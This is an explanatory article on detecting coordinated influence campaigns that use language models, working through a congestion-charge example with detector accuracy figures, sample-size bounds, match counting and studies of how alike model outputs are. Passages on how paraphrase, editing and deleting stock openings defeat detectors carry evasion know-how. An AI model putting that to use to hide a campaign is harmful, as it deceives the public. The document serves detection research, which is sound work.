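# Detecting coordinated misuse of AI from similarity across many outputs

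## What is being detected, and why look at many outputs at once?

A language model can write a product review, a letter to a regulator or a political post in seconds and at almost no cost. Most people who use one for this write on their own behalf. Others run a campaign, a set of messages or accounts that one person or group (the operator) controls for one purpose but makes look independent. Campaigns are older than AI, but *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the research firm Graphika, reports that AI has helped operators produce them faster and at larger scale. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. Investigators can examine such messages one at a time, or examine the whole set and ask whether the messages are more alike than they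 would be if unconnected people had produced them.

Suppose that 200 accounts post in favour of a city's new congestion charge during one week. One mentions a daughter with asthma. Another complains about a bus stuck behind delivery vans. Each post is about thirty words long, and any resident could have written it. But the posts are oddly similar when read together. Forty of the posters say they were sceptical at first. Most go from a small personal detail to the same two benefits, in the same order, and nobody gets the scheme's name wrong. These patterns only show up across the whole set, so a moderator who reviews each post on its own will miss them.

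Fact-checking would not help much, because the posts need not contain anything false. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) distinguishes disinformation from astroturfing, the staging of grassroots support, on this basis. Astroturfing deceives by making it look as if many people independently hold a view.

### Three conclusions that often run together

Someone who reads the 200 posts might conclude that a model wrote them, that one operator is behind them, or that somebody is misusing AI. These are separate claims, though they are easy to conflate, and each can be true when the other two are false.

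Plenty of AI-written text involves no campaign or misuse. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) studied how ordinary professionals work, scoring 995,629 LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors for AI involvement. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found AI writing in the press too. Dawkins and colleagues point out that a model can also help people write clearly in a language they know poorly. Suppose a lawful advocacy group is behind the congestion posts. It asks members who support the charge to speak up, offers them a model to help with drafting, and says so on its website. A model wrote the posts and one organisation prompted them, but each post expresses the view of a real supporter.

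A troll farm can run a coordinated, deceptive campaign without machine-written text. In *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*, Swed and Giemza describe the Russian effort to influence the 2016 US presidential election, in which hundreds of workers ran bots and fake accounts from St. Petersburg. People did the writing for this single operator, so even a perfect detector of machine text would not have detected the campaign.

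A single operator may also be doing nothing wrong, as when a supermarket chain posts one human-written job advert in 200 towns. And misuse does not require a campaign. A fraudster who sends one pensioner one message from a "grandson" in trouble, for instance, has committed fraud whether or not a model wrote it. Looking across many outputs cannot help with that case, because there is no second text to compare the message with.

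*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes the same slide in the marking of student essays. A teacher goes from a statistical resemblance to a claim about the kind of source, then to a claim about what a particular student did, and then to a claim that the student broke the rules. Each step needs its own evidence. Researchers on influence operations already make a similar separation between actors, behaviours and content, as OpenAI notes in its work on forecasting misuse. The wording of 200 posts is content, and alone it will rarely show who paid for them, which is a question about actors.

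### Judging one text at a time

The obvious place to start is a single-output detector, a tool that judges from one text alone whether a model wrote it. On clean text the best ones are good. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) gave the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero 200 human texts and 200 unedited texts from recent models, and neither made a mistake. (Zero errors in 200 is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1.5%, which would be a lot of people on a large platform.)

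Campaign posts are harder to classify, partly because they are short. Many detectors add up small clues from each word, chiefly how predictable it is to a language model, and thirty words supply few clues. The scores of human writing also spread out as texts get shorter, according to *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), so a cutoff that is safe for essays falsely flags many more people when applied to short posts. When *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut essays of about 300 words down to 50 in steps, every detector got worse. The LinkedIn study left out all posts under 50 words for this reason, which would have excluded all 200 posts about the congestion charge.

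Short text weakens some detectors more than others. Performance is usually measured by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random item of the kind it is meant to find above a random item of the other kind. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, then tested detectors on the results. Binoculars, a widely used general detector, reached 0.62 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.78 on those above 150. Their own best classifier, trained on similar imitations, reached 0.92 and 0.99. Detection can therefore work on short text when the training material resembles the target, but the same classifier fell to 0.71 on messages from real AI-driven Twitter accounts, which were not in its training data.

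Editing makes detection even less reliable. *SnapJudge* (2026) compared detectors on passages that AI had edited, with each general detector's cutoff set at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The false-positive rate is the share of organic items (those from outside the campaign or, in this case, from human writers) that a detector wrongly flags, so at 0.1% it flags ten human posts in 10,000. At that setting, Binoculars caught 0.9% of the edited passages. The best detector, which was designed for edited text, caught 59%, but only 6% when AI had polished one sentence in ten. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found errors in both directions. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts that a model had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. When a rewriting tool had reworked AI-written abstracts, both detectors missed more than 96% of them, so they flagged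 the lightly edited human work more often than the reworked AI work.

Paraphrase has a similar effect. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), three commercial detectors scored 81% to 84% on plainly paraphrased AI text and 52% to 71% on text that a tool had paraphrased to sound more human, though with only 49 samples. The result closest to the congestion posts comes from Dawkins and colleagues, who generated short posts that took sides on divisive topics. On the hardest set, from models adapted to the platform's style, off-the-shelf detectors were right 49% to 52% of the time and human readers 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

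Even a good detector can have low precision when its target is rare. Precision is the share of flagged items that are flagged correctly, which matters most to someone reviewing them. Schnell gives the example of 10,000 essays, 100 of them AI-generated, and a detector that classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 95 of the AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so its precision is 95 out of 590, or 16%. If half the essays were AI-generated, its precision would be 95%.

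### Pooled scores

Weak scores become more useful when many are combined. A pooled score combines the single-output detector's results for one account, topic or period. The simplest version is their average, in which random errors partly cancel. Trokhymovych and colleagues tried this on the Twitter accounts mentioned above. The nine detectors they tested had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.72 on single messages, and between 0.67 and 0.99 when scores were averaged over each account's messages. With just twenty messages per account, one detector reached about 0.97. This is strong evidence that pooling works, but the test was easy, because the accounts predate current models and researchers had originally found them through messages that gave them away.

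The same thing happens with websites. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) found that scores for individual pages from human-built and AI-built sites overlapped. Its method instead classified each site by the distribution of scores across at least 15 of its pages, and got all 120 test sites right. The method wrongly flagged 16 (1.2%) of 1,315 sites that a web archive had crawled entirely before ChatGPT existed.

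Pooling requires two things in advance. One is knowing which texts belong together. Texts from a single account or website are already grouped, but the congestion posts are not, because they come from 200 accounts with one post each. An analyst could pool everything written about the charge that week, but that would average the campaign's posts together with those of real residents.

The other requirement is text of known origin, which is needed to interpret the scores. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) is a careful example. It compares average scores between communities and periods and does not label individual posts. To convert a rise in the average into a share of AI-written posts, the study sampled 300 real posts from before ChatGPT, had four models write counterparts, and ran those through the same detector. Without such a check, pooling can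 make matters worse. If a detector gives high scores to people who write formulaic English, averaging a hundred posts by one of them produces a stable score that wrongly suggests AI use.

A pooled score bears on whether a model did the writing. It cannot link one account to another.

### Mutual similarity

An analyst can make that link using mutual similarity, which is how closely the texts in a set resemble each other, whoever wrote them. The analyst doesn't need to know which model was involved, or whether one was, so this method can detect a troll farm working from a script as readily as a chatbot. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) deliberately do not try to determine who or what wrote each message. They score sources on similarity of meaning, repeated phrasing, narrowness of vocabulary and bursts of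 activity. They warn against relying on any one signal because the Russian-language channel Rybar scored highest on similarity of meaning but lowest on the combined score.

A set of 200 posts contains 19,900 pairs, too many to compare by eye. Software therefore turns each post into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. "The buses finally run on time" and "my 38 isn't late any more" share no words, but a good embedding model puts them near each other. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. To calculate it, the software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. The toy embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and two embeddings that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1.

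Whether 0.8 is high depends on the baseline, which is the similarity to expect among independent authors writing on the same subject. For the congestion posts, it would come from unconnected residents who wrote about the charge in the same week. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters, using answers from 43 language models. Answers to unrelated prompts had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11, and 0.8 would exceed 99.95% of such pairs. But answers to the same prompt had a median of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Of those pairs, 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8, so 0.8 is fairly ordinary by that baseline. Both baselines come from models. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but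 did not use them because they suspected that most were AI-generated.

A raw cosine cutoff also means very little without the name of the embedding model, because different models can give the same pair of texts different cosines. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six embedding models on the same 1,379 pairs of sentences. The models ranked the pairs about equally well, but a cutoff of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another. Human raters put 24.5% of the pairs at that level. Converting each model's cosines to the scale of human ratings removed most of the disagreement.

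If the similarity exceeds a fair baseline, the texts probably have a common source. That source might be an operator, a press agency that many outlets copy, or the language model itself, since models tend to return the same few answers and two strangers who make the same request can receive nearly identical text.

The measures can also differ sharply on a single task. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, planted ten AI-written channels among up to 195 real ones on the messaging platform Telegram. Their detector looked for posts from different channels with a cosine of at least 0.85 (on their embedding model's own scale) within six hours. When each planted channel posted a paraphrase of the campaign's message once a day, the AUC was 0.94, but precision among the ten most suspicious channels was only 10%. An AUC of 0.94 leaves 6% of the real channels ranked above a typical planted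 one, and 6% of 195 is about twelve, enough to fill the top ten. In a harder version, each planted channel put the message in its own voice. A cutoff low enough to catch eight of the ten then had a false-positive rate of 16.6%, or about 32 real channels, four for every planted channel caught.

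## Why can many texts reveal what one text cannot?

A resident and a language model could write the same thirty-word post about the congestion charge. If they did, even the best detector would have to guess from the text which of them wrote it. How often it has to guess depends on how much human and machine writing overlap, which statisticians measure with the total variation distance.

To define it, imagine a list of every possible post with two probabilities beside each: the chance that a human writer produces that post, and the chance that the model does. Take the difference between the two, ignore any minus sign, add up the differences over the whole list, and halve the total:

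TV = ½ Σ |P_human(x) − P_model(x)|

The result is 0 when the two sources produce every post equally often, and 1 when no post could come from both. Nobody can write out this list for real language, so consider a simplified case. Suppose 50% of human posts about the charge open with a personal detail, 60% of the model's posts do, and the two sources are otherwise identical. Then TV = ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

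For each post, the best possible detector picks the source more likely to produce it, and it is wrong whenever the post came from the other source. Schnell shows that if human and machine posts are equally common, this detector's error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). In the example that is 45%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing at random. No detector can do better on a single post, because the post doesn't contain enough information to identify its source reliably.

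### Must detection fail as models improve?

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved that no detector's AUC can exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text. The cap is just under 0.6 at a distance of 0.1, and 0.68 at 0.2. A detector that catches 90% of machine text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text needs a distance of at least 0.89. They argued that the distance will shrink as better models imitate people more closely, making reliable detection increasingly difficult.

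The proof is sound, but the shrinking distance is an assumption, as Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge. Part of their evidence for it comes from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model released in four sizes. They could not compute the distance over its full vocabulary, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. By that measure, the larger versions were closer to real web text. But merging words into groups can hide differences and cannot create them, so the true distances may be much larger than the measured ones. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 only to imitate web text. Developers now train their models further to give answers that people prefer, which need not bring the writing closer to that of ordinary people.

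*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same cap to a batch of texts instead of one. Its motivating example is a Twitter account whose many posts were all written by a person or all by a model. If the posts are independent, the total variation distance between a human batch and a machine batch rises towards 1 as the batch grows, as long as the distance for a single post is greater than zero, however small.

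In the personal-detail example, the best detector is wrong 45% of the time when it sees one post. With 100 posts from the same source, it can count how many open with a personal detail and answer "model" if the share is 55% or more. It is then wrong only when chance moves the share five percentage points from its expected value toward the wrong answer, which happens about 16% of the time. The error rate falls to about 8% with 200 posts and about 2% with 400.

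Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of samples needed on the order of

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUC))

where AUC is the level of performance wanted. Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of posts, while going from an AUC of 0.9 to 0.99 only doubles it. This is best read as the requirement for a subtle difference, such as a slight fondness for personal details. A rare but unmistakable difference takes fewer posts. If 10% of the model's posts contained a phrase that no human ever used, the distance would again be 0.1, but 44 posts would be enough to see the phrase at least once 99% of the time.

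So the two results are compatible, as Schnell also points out, because one describes what happens as the distance shrinks and the other describes how much evidence can make up for it. The guarantee that text is "always detectable in principle" helps in practice only when there is enough text. If the distance in the example fell from 0.1 to 0.01, reaching a 2% error rate would take 40,000 posts instead of 400, and hardly any account has posted that much.

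Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments are consistent with their theorem, although one result looks too good. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If detector scores follow normal distributions, a second independent passage should raise the AUC to only about 0.81. Something besides the extra evidence probably contributed, perhaps the way they built the pairs from a limited stock of passages.

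### What the sample sizes assume

The formula relies on three assumptions, and a real campaign can break all of them.

The posts have to be independent, meaning that once the source is known, seeing one post does not help to predict the next. Suppose an operator writes ten drafts and has a model reword each of them twenty times. If rewording leaves the openings alone, the 200 posts contain only ten independent choices about how to open. In the example, ten independent posts give an error rate of about 37%, compared with 8% for 200. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent texts, and the number of texts required rises with the size of each related group and how strongly its members depend on each other. Although this dependence makes pooled scores less reliable, it helps detection by mutual similarity, since twenty rewordings of one draft tend to look alike.

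Detection also requires knowing both distributions. The ideal detector calculates how probable the whole batch is under each source and chooses the source that gives the higher probability, but nobody has those probabilities. Schnell argues that human writing has no single distribution to estimate, because a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist working in a second language write so differently. Models' writing also varies with the version and the prompt. Suppose a parents' group joins the debate about the charge, and 60% of its members' posts open with a personal detail, usually a child. A detector calibrated on residents in general would mistake a batch of 400 of their posts for the model's about 98% of the time, and collecting more posts would push it further toward the wrong answer.

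Finally, the whole batch has to come from one source, and the analyst has to know that it does. If only a fraction of the posts come from the model, the distance is multiplied by that fraction, and the required number of posts is divided by its square. If the 200 campaign posts are mixed into 100,000 organic ones, about one post in 500 belongs to the campaign, and the share that opens with a personal detail moves from 50% to 50.02%. The analyst would need about 100 million posts to detect that shift with a 2% error rate.

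### Pooling scores from one source

Averaging works well when the texts do share a source. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) tested nine detectors on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and blog posts, none longer than about a hundred words. On single Reddit comments, the general detectors Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.79. When they averaged scores over only a handful of documents, all nine detectors came close to perfect, even when measured only at false-positive rates of 1% or less. This is roughly what the arithmetic predicts, since averaging ten independent scores raises an AUC of 0.79 to more than 0.99 under the bell-curve assumption. Even text altered to avoid detection became separable from human text as the number of documents grew.

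Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that judgements about an account or a student should rest on several writing samples. This is sensible, but their test was easier than a real investigation in one respect. Their collection held one text per human author, so an average over several human texts apparently mixed different people, whose quirks cancel out. An average over texts from a single account holder would still contain that person's quirks.

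Grouping by author is also sometimes necessary. *Binoculars* needs at least 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than most social media posts contain. *PILOT* (2025), which describes a tool for customising social media feeds, deals with this by joining each author's recent posts before scoring them. It skips anyone with fewer than 280 characters in total, so it would skip all 200 accounts in the congestion campaign.

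Pooling also needs a sensible rule for when to flag an account. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, show that a rule that flags an account as soon as any one of its posts looks machine-written will eventually flag nearly everybody. If a detector correctly classifies 99% of human posts, this rule flags 63% of human accounts by their hundredth post and 95% by their three hundredth.

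The alternative works like a series of bets. The software starts with an imaginary fortune of 1. For each new post from the account, it draws a text from a collection known to be human, scores both, and stakes part of the fortune on the difference. It flags the account if the fortune reaches 20. If the account's scores have the same average as the human collection's, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the software keeps watching. If the averages differ, the software learns which way to bet and the fortune tends to grow.

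The limit still allows up to 500 false alarms among 10,000 human accounts, though an analyst can reduce that number by requiring a larger fortune. It also covers only people whose average score matches the human collection's. Given enough posts, the method will flag a person whose natural style scores a little higher.

### Counting matches within a set

One way to measure mutual similarity is to count how often two posts match.

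Suppose that each post makes one main point, or idea, and that a source picks idea number i with probability pᵢ. The chance that two independent posts both pick idea i is pᵢ × pᵢ. Adding this up over all ideas gives the chance that the two posts match, which is the collision probability:

c = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

A source that chooses evenly among 100 ideas has a collision probability of 100 × (1/100)², or 1 in 100. A source that picks one idea 10% of the time and otherwise almost never repeats itself has about the same collision probability, because 0.1² is also 1 in 100. A source with a very large range of ideas can therefore still be detectable if it favours a few of them.

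*Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) analyses tests built on this quantity. The expected number of matching pairs is the number of pairs multiplied by c. The 200 congestion posts form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. If c, the probability that two posts share an idea, is 1 in 100, an analyst should expect 199 matching pairs. If it is 1 in 10,000, the analyst should expect about 2.

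These two rates are only for illustration, but the difference between 199 and 2 is far too big to be luck. Diakonikolas and colleagues also derive how much the count varies. The standard deviation (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is about 1.4 pairs for a source that chooses evenly among 10,000 ideas, and about 14 for one that chooses evenly among 100. For the source with one favourite idea, it is about 85, because the count depends heavily on how many posts happen to use the favourite. Even that source would be very unlikely to produce a count near 2.

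Matches accumulate quickly because the number of pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of posts. Twenty posts form only 190 pairs and would yield about two matches at the higher rate. The same arithmetic explains the birthday paradox, in which a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two who share a birthday. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) applied it to image generators. If samples of a certain size often contain a duplicate, the number of distinct images the generator effectively produces is probably about the square of that size. The paper includes the same caution about favourites, since a generator that produces one image 10% of the time will fail this duplicate test however many other images it can make.

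Counting matches requires a rule for deciding when two posts share an idea, and a loose rule will produce matches among unconnected people. It also requires a fair baseline, because residents who have all read the same newspaper article will match more often than 1 time in 10,000.

### Comparing two sets

One way to get a baseline is to collect a second set of posts from people known to be unconnected, and to test whether the two sets could have come from the same source. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. A common version uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, apply to machine text. Its square is

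(average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If the sets come from the same source, all three averages should be about equal and the result should be near zero. The similarity measure can be graded, like cosine similarity, or it can be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as in *AgentProv* (2026), a method for checking which model an AI service is really running. With a 1-or-0 measure, the test only requires counting matches. Suppose campaign posts match each other 1 time in 100, while resident posts match each other, and match campaign posts, 1 time in 10,000. The squared discrepancy is 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.0002 = 0.0099, nearly all of it from matches within the campaign.

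To find out whether a result could be due to chance, the analyst mixes the two sets, splits them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and calculates the discrepancy again. If only three of 1,000 such shuffles produce a discrepancy at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.003.

How well this works depends heavily on the similarity measure. Zhang and colleagues treated the sentences of a paragraph as a set and compared them with human sentences. The test detected 26% of ChatGPT paragraphs with a basic similarity measure and 93% with one trained on 3,100 example paragraphs. For models missing from the training examples, it detected 60% to 78%. Mixing sources also lowered detection. An earlier training method detected 91% of ChatGPT paragraphs, but only 62% of machine paragraphs when they came from ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues' own training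 method detected 80% of that mix.

A small p-value means that the two sets differ, but they may differ for innocent reasons, such as being written by cyclists rather than drivers, or in March rather than April. With the all-or-nothing measure, enough samples will reveal any difference in how often the options occur. A related problem is checking whether a company's service runs the model it advertises, for which *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses the maximum mean discrepancy. When *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) evaluated this test, it detected a compressed version of a smaller model less than 20% of the time. Yet it could also measure a large discrepancy between two copies of the same model, because different services ran it with different software. If software differences can separate two copies of one model, a difference between two groups of people is poor evidence of a campaign.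 High similarity within one set is stronger evidence than a difference between sets.

### Finding 200 posts among 100,000

So far, the analyst has had the 200 campaign posts already separated from other posts. On a real platform they are mixed in with everyone else's, which makes the analyst's problem very different.

If the campaign's 200 posts are mixed into 100,000 organic ones, its 199 matching pairs become hard to find. The organic posts form about five billion pairs, so even if only 1 in 10,000 matches, they produce about 500,000 matching pairs. An analyst who inspected matching pairs at random would look at about 2,500 for each one in which both posts came from the campaign.

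Looking for unusually popular ideas doesn't help much either. An organic post matches about ten others. A campaign post matches about twelve, ten organic and two from the campaign, assuming the campaign's ideas are as common among residents as any others.

The table shows how the signal weakens as the number of organic posts grows. Its values are based on assumed match rates of 1 in 100 for pairs of campaign posts and 1 in 10,000 for all other pairs.

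| Organic posts mixed with the 200 | Matches expected if every post were organic | Matches expected with the campaign | Typical chance fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 199 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 72 | 269 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 5,201 | 5,398 | 72 |
| 100,000 | 501,997 | 502,194 | 709 |

The campaign adds 197 matches in every row. That increase is unmistakable among 1,000 organic posts and suggestive among 10,000, but among 100,000 it is less than a third of an ordinary fluctuation. Detection in the last row is even harder than it looks, because the calculation assumes the organic rate is known exactly. If the true rate were 0.1% higher than the analyst believed, organic posts alone would produce 500 more matches than expected.

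Detection therefore depends on first sorting the posts into groups in which a campaign would make up a large share. Grouping by account works when each account posts a lot, but not when 200 accounts post once each. Grouping by time works if the operator posts in a burst. If all 200 posts appeared on an evening when residents wrote 1,000, the second row of the table would apply. But real people post in bursts too, such as on the evening the council announces the charge. Grouping by topic can narrow 100,000 posts about the city to those that praise the charge for cleaner air and faster buses, but these are also the posts most likely to match for innocent reasons.

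An analyst should not group texts by how similar they are and then treat their similarity as evidence of a campaign. The 200 most similar posts out of 100,000 will be very similar whether or not there is a campaign. It is safer to group posts by something other than wording, such as posting times or account creation dates, and then test the wording. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. An analyst who checks 1,000 separate hours, with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each, should expect about ten false alarms even if there is no campaign.

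## How alike are the outputs of language models?

The calculation for the congestion posts used illustrative rates of 1 in 100 for two campaign posts sharing an idea and 1 in 10,000 for any other two posts. The real rates depend on how much a language model repeats itself and how much unconnected people repeat each other. Researchers have measured repetition in models far more often than in people.

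### Fifty answers to the same prompt

Early tests of repetition mostly used narrow tasks, such as asking a model for a random name or number. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) instead used 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations, including requests for a tweet about a sunrise walk, a motto for a page about wealth and success, and a short advert for phone cases. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, at settings that allow its wording to vary. For each combination of model and prompt, Jiang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity over all 1,225 pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations.

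That figure covers 25 models, chosen as the largest or strongest of their families. Across the full list of more than 70 models it is about 70%, ranging from 20% for a tiny Qwen model to 92% for a large commercial Qwen model. The models' outputs were only slightly less similar on prompts with more room for variety. Their average similarity was 0.800 on prompts that at least one human judge thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, compared with 0.837 on the other prompts.

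Different models also gave similar answers to the same prompt, with an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. In their phone-case adverts, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models returned the identical motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." An operator who needs slogans and product copy is asking for text much like what these prompts requested.

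### Alike compared with what?

For comparison with these scores, Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random from the whole collection, and every pair scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this baseline is far too low. A random pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two people's answers to the same question would be more alike than that. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as "only a reference for the similarity scale, not a matched baseline".

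The stricter baseline from Schaeffer and colleagues, which had medians of 0.70 to 0.72, uses pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. They found such pairs in two ways. For 50 prompts, they grouped the answers of 43 models by their embeddings and compared answers from different groups. Because this uses embeddings to check embeddings, they also had a language model read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and label the main idea of each answer. The share of pairs with similarity above 0.8 was 32% using the embedding groups and 20% using the labels.

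Some repetition remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues also tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, and 61.2% of pairs still exceeded 0.8, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for different-idea pairs. Part of the excess may come from each model's own style, because one model wrote both answers in the pairs behind the 61.2%, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models. Whether the excess is style or ideas matters a lot in a debate about whether AI narrows human creativity, but it matters less to someone looking for a campaign, since unconnected people would not share a style either.

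### One river and a long tail

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly, because cosine scores do not measure how many ideas a model has. They asked 15 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time, and used a language model to record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Another 33 images, such as a glacier and a candle, were rarer. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers gave several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river.

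Jiang and colleagues described the time metaphors from 25 models as forming two clusters, one around a river and one around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 time metaphors that Jiang's team had collected from a different selection of 43 models, and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. These data therefore have one dominant image and many rare ones.

These shares can replace the made-up match rate. If 85.1% of single-metaphor answers use a river, two picked at random will match at least 72% of the time, since 0.851² is 0.72. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Across all twelve, the most common idea took up 39% of answers on average, so at least 15% of pairs would still match. At that rate, 200 posts would contain about 3,000 matching pairs instead of 199.

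Neither study includes human answers for comparison, so we can't tell how much this similarity would help detection. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and if you asked 200 strangers for a metaphor about time, a good many might choose a river too.

### Comparing models with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with people's. It uses 390 prompts in 13 languages, each answered by several people, from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote for training chatbots. 23 models answered each prompt 50 times. The average cosine similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people.

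Davey and colleagues used the same embedding model as the other two studies, so the main figures from all three can go on one scale, although the prompts differ.

| Texts compared | Cosine similarity | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Models' answers to unrelated prompts | 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two people's answers to the same prompt | 0.657 (mean) | Davey and colleagues |
| Models' answers to the same prompt, with different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
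| Two models' answers to the same prompt | 0.750 (mean) | Davey and colleagues |
| One model's answers to the same prompt | 0.857 (mean) | Davey and colleagues |

For campaign detection, the right comparison is between one model and several people, because an operator with a single model is pretending to be many people. The gap in that comparison is 0.200. Comparing different models with different people shrinks it to 0.093. This is more even-handed, since a person who had to answer the same question 50 times would also get repetitive.

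The gap also appeared with two other embedding models, which gave 0.870 against 0.727 and 0.866 against 0.666. Davey and colleagues then ran a check without embeddings. They took every run of four consecutive characters in each answer and divided the number of runs that two answers share by the number that appear in either. For example, "charge" contains three runs ("char", "harg" and "arge") and "charged" adds a fourth ("rged"), so the two words score 3/4. Answers from one model averaged 0.275 on this measure, and answers from different people averaged 0.133. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could have inflated the overlap, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the scores, to 0.268 and 0.130.

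The exception was Basque, in which two people's answers resembled each other more than two models' answers did. Basque also had the smallest gap between how alike one model's answers were and how alike different people's answers were. This gap was generally larger in languages that a model translates into well. Similarity may therefore be a weaker clue to campaigns in small languages, although poor writing might reveal those campaigns. Some of the smallest models looked varied in Japanese and Basque only because they produced incoherent text.

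The study has about three human answers per prompt, which is enough to estimate an average over 390 prompts but gives little evidence of how often two unconnected people write something nearly identical. False accusations depend on how often that happens, and an average of 0.657 is compatible with it being rare or fairly common. Davey and colleagues also tested only open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Jiang and colleagues included commercial models, most of which were among the more repetitive, but did not compare them with people.

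What an analyst can learn about the congestion posts depends on which row of the table is used as the baseline. Comparing them with posts about unrelated subjects would only confirm that all 200 are about the congestion charge. Posts about the charge from residents in general are a better baseline, but they include posts by opponents, and supporters' posts resemble each other more than they resemble critics' posts. The fairest baseline is a set of posts of similar length written in the same week by unconnected supporters. Because these supporters have followed the same news, their posts may well score above the 0.657 for volunteers answering open questions, and the analyst would have to measure how far above.

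### Similar meaning in different words

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared embedding similarity with readers' judgments in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form, with three ratings for each pair. The embedding similarity of whole answers had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning, where 1 means identical rankings of the pairs and 0 means unrelated rankings. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.606. The embeddings had no significant relation to the ratings of form. One pair had a cosine similarity of 0.852, but readers gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

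This matters for the congestion posts, which look odd largely because of their form, especially the order of their points. A single embedding of the whole post could easily miss that pattern, yet rate two independent posts as similar because both mention buses and clean air.

Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 25 measures of content, wording, layout and style. The models' answers were similar in content but differed in wording. Stock openings and closings distinguished the models best. Two answers from the same model mismatched on stock openings about 7% of the time, while answers from two different models mismatched 32%, close to the 36% for random pairs. Shared wording and habits are therefore better evidence that texts came from a single model than shared meaning is. But an operator can easily delete a chatbot's opening line, so the habits that best distinguished chat answers may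 be missing from published posts.

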